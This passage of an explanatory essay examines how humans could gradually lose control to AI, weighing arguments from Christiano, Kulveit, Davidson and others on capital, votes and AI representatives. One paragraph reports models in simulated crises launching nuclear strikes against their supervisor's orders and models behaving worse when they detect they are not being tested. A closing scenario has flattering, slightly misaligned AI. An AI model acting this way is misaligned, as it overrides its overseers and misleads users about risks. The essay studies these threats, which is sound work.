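The assumption fails if people don't have aligned AI as capable as the unaligned kind. It can also fail because people are more fragile than machines. An AI that threatens to release a deadly virus can't be deterred by the same threat, since the virus wouldn't harm it. People who care little about the distant future may spend resources that others would invest, though Christiano thought this would reduce their influence only once. He also worried that people would give their resources to an unaligned AI because they mistakenly thought it was a good idea.

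Wei Dai, who writes about AI and decision theory, argued that an AI that respects its user's short-term wishes will also respect the user's mistakes, and that a rival that makes no such concessions can exploit them. Christiano replied that he had in mind broader wishes than "start a car company", closer to making money for the user and then ensuring "that I remain in control of that company and its profits".

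He also meant what users would prefer if they had thought the matter through. This makes the AI more competitive, because it no longer has to follow every hasty instruction. But the user hasn't done that thinking, so she can't easily tell whether the AI has correctly guessed what she would conclude. She may keep her share of the world's influence without effectively controlling how the AI uses it.

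### The price of serving people

Even if aligned companies can copy their rivals' methods, paying their owners leaves them less to reinvest. Suppose two companies start with equal capital and earn 20% on it each year. One reinvests everything. The other pays a tenth of its profit to its owners, so it grows by 18%. After 50 years, the ratio of the second company's capital to the first's is

(1.18 / 1.20)^50 ≈ 0.43.

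The second company's share of the combined capital has fallen from half to about 30%. But the company is about 3,900 times as large as when it started, and in the fiftieth year alone it pays its owners 67 times its original capital. Its owners have lost influence relative to the other company while becoming extremely rich.

The table shows how the result changes if the second company treats its owners differently. The first company still reinvests everything and grows by 20% a year.

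| What the second company does | Its yearly growth | Its share after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Pays out a tenth of its profit | 18% | 30% |
| Pays out a fixed sum, equal to a tenth of its first year's profit | 18%, rising towards 20% | 47% |
| Pays out half of its profit | 10% | 1% |
| Pays out nothing, but earns only 15% because it waits for people | 15% | 11% |

A fixed payment costs little because the company soon outgrows it. Much of what people need also stays roughly fixed, since people don't eat a thousand times as much when the economy grows a thousandfold. Waiting for people costs more in this example because it lowers the return on all of the company's capital. Owners who want to protect their position would therefore do better to keep their dividends and give up their meetings. They would then be rich but have only nominal control of a company they no longer understood.

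Higher returns would also widen the gap faster. If both companies earned 100% a year and the second paid out a tenth of its earnings, its share would fall to 7% after 50 years. The gap would also widen faster if protecting people from pollution or attack took up a large part of the economy, which Christiano thought implausible.

In Christiano's own example, if most of the world saved 99% of its income and one person saved 95%, that person's share would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. With steady returns, it would fall by only about a third, which strengthens his point. He added that taxes already move far more than this from savers to spenders, and that losing a war can leave people much worse off than slow growth does. Someone who expects owning shares to keep her safe therefore depends on governments to protect property and keep the peace.

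### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, doubt that governments and companies would keep protecting people who contribute nothing. People influence these institutions openly by voting and choosing what to buy, but the institutions have also served people because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A government that relies on taxes from wages loses money if its workers are sick or poorly educated. If AI companies paid nearly all the taxes, the government could close half the schools without losing much revenue. Some states that rely on oil already depend very little on taxing their citizens.

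When people lose influence in one area, they can lose it in others too. Companies that no longer need workers can spend more on lobbying for weaker laws, which then let them replace more workers. If AI produces most news and entertainment, it may shape what people think is normal, including how much they should leave to AI. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people lose influence but may live well, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure even what they need. The two companies in the example illustrate relative disempowerment.

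In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, compared people's position to that of the English aristocracy. Aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, yet the Industrial Revolution created a huge new source of wealth that mostly went to others. Kings, too, once had absolute power and became figureheads. The comparison with landowners is better because they lost standing while keeping their property, and many stayed rich. English kings were forced to give up power. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I in 1649, and James II lost his throne in 1688 after another revolt, so later kings knew what could happen if they resisted.

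People could begin to lose control of their decisions while they still work alongside AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that teams of people and AI assistants will compete with people working alone before AI competes by itself. If assistants lead their users towards choices they wouldn't have made alone, and the teams still win because they are more productive, those choices will shape a growing share of important work. For example, a newspaper could lose its readers to a rival whose editors accept every headline their assistant suggests, even though the assistant never refuses an instruction.

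### Ownership, votes and protest

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, finds much of this unconvincing unless AI is misaligned. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that people will own the capital when wages disappear, so the income will go to them. Competition gives owners a reason to let AI run their businesses unsupervised, but not to give those businesses away. Aligned AI can invest their money as skilfully as anyone else's, and if AI systems earn wages of their own, governments can take more than half in tax.

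Davidson agrees that most people could lose influence this way, because few of them own much capital. But he doesn't see why the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would lose theirs, since they would have truthful advisers and a strong interest in making a deal. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

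The paper's defenders reply that the safety of property depends on the state that enforces it. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but a pensioner who loses her pension may go hungry, and in an automated economy nearly everyone would be in the pensioner's position. Owning something in name may also give people little control over it. The British tax office, for example, is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king doesn't decide how the government spends the money.

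Votes may protect people better than property does. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a corporate form for AI agents, considers the objection that this would speed up gradual disempowerment. It answers that governments can tax the gains from automation and give the money to people who lose their jobs, and that "humans will retain the power to vote, elect representatives, and regulate AI". There is some evidence that votes can protect people even when their labor isn't needed. Retired people mostly don't work or serve in armies, yet rich democracies spend heavily on their pensions and health care, probably in large part because so many of them vote. But younger voters also have a reason to support pensions, since they expect to retire one day.

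Elections also need someone to enforce their results. In August 1991, a coup in Moscow collapsed after elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, an order that perfectly obedient machines would have carried out. Officials, soldiers and engineers who refuse improper orders are a check on whoever gives them. Replacing these people with AI that obeys its owner removes that check, unless the AI's designers build in limits that the owner can't switch off.

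People may also resist long before they lose their influence. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario for including only feedback that makes matters worse, so that society slides towards disaster "without meaningful opposition". He expects protest movements, counter-movements and open conflict, and thinks that the expectation of powerful AI could disrupt society before the technology does. Such resistance would make a smooth decline less likely, but it could still fail. People have more leverage while companies depend on their work, because a strike has little effect on an employer who doesn't need the strikers. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a forum post from 2026, adds that the argument for gradual disempowerment assumes institutions now serve people well enough to notice and correct their mistakes.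 Where institutions already fail to do this, people have less to lose, but they are also less able to defend themselves.

Davidson also expects people to have time to respond, with help from AI. He doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long, because millions of AI systems could work on alignment while the problem develops. But their help depends on them doing the work faithfully, and some models in the simulated crises launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. A model that can tell when it is being tested may also behave worse in real use.

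### A representative for everyone

If the danger is that companies and states will have better AI than ordinary people, one remedy is to give each person an AI that works only for them. *Gradual Disempowerment* recommends developing such AI representatives, but Jan Kulveit, its lead author, explains in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* why they would not be enough.

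Companies and governments would have AI representatives too, and they could afford better ones. Someone who sues a large company today faces more expensive lawyers, but those lawyers are still human, and a clever opponent can outwit them. With AI, the side that pays for a more capable model and more computing time may reason better, in addition to having more staff. Kulveit also expects companies to gain more from AI than individuals, because a company today has to divide its thinking among many people who misunderstand one another, while copies of an AI can share what they know and work towards one goal.

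Suppose a bank overcharges a million customers by $20 each. A customer's AI shouldn't spend more than $20 fighting the charge, while the bank can spend millions to protect its $20 million. If the customers' representatives pool their claims, they can match the bank's spending, and AI could make pooling much easier. But they need a court that accepts joint claims and can make the bank pay. Kulveit concludes that people need "something like a state" that is itself committed to strengthening its citizens.

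One reader of his post proposed a system of that kind. The government would give every citizen an equally powerful AI representative, and these AIs would debate under fixed rules, like a parliament as large as the population. The reader accepted that the government would also have to ban more powerful private AI, or rich and reckless people would get ahead. A country that did this alone might fall behind others.

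The proposal raises the question of whom a government's AI should obey. If it serves the president personally, it could make him a dictator. If it serves the state as an institution, officials may come to approve whatever it recommends. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit warns that people who imagine AI answering to each of them are assuming that individuals have already taken a great deal of power from states and companies.

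### Who would be left in control

"People lose control" can mean several different outcomes, and the disagreement is easier to judge if we consider them separately. Every outcome in the table could happen even if AI does what its owners ask.

| Outcome | Who can still change what AI does | How it could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Owners keep control, and ownership is widespread | Most people, as shareholders and voters | Voters can still tax and regulate AI, and rivals agree on limits |
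| A few owners keep control | The leaders of some companies and states | AI obeys whoever can afford it, and most people lose their wages and leverage |
| Nobody keeps control | No person or group that could act in time | Every leader would prefer to slow down, but none can do so alone |

Obedient AI makes it less likely that all humans lose control, because leaders can get honest warnings and their own systems won't turn on them. But it doesn't by itself stop a few owners from taking control from everyone else, and it may help them. Most people would then have lost control to those owners, not to AI. Christiano's question about shareholders doesn't address this, since someone who owns no shares gets nothing from a company that is loyal to its shareholders.

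Better alignment could also encourage rivals to delegate more. In the delegation game with a loss of 700 per accident, both sides keep human sign-off when the chance of an accident is 5%. If better alignment reduces that chance to 4%, automating becomes the better choice for each side, and each can expect −6 instead of 50. Reducing the chance to 1% would raise the expected payoff to 36, which is still worse than keeping sign-off unless automation brings other benefits. Honest AI advisers might help rivals negotiate an agreement to keep sign-off, though compliance would still be hard to verify.

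Davidson tried to describe how everyone could lose control without AI seeking power. In his scenario, about 20 leading AI companies compete in several rival blocs, and they gain an advantage by releasing slightly misaligned systems. People come to think it's fine for AI to sometimes pursue its own aims. Truthful AI is still on sale, but most customers prefer systems that flatter them and play down the risks. Those who object use less AI and start fewer companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. Unlike the boards in Critch's story, most people in this scenario no longer want to slow down. Davidson found his scenario more convincing than he had expected, though still less worrying than a small group seizing power.
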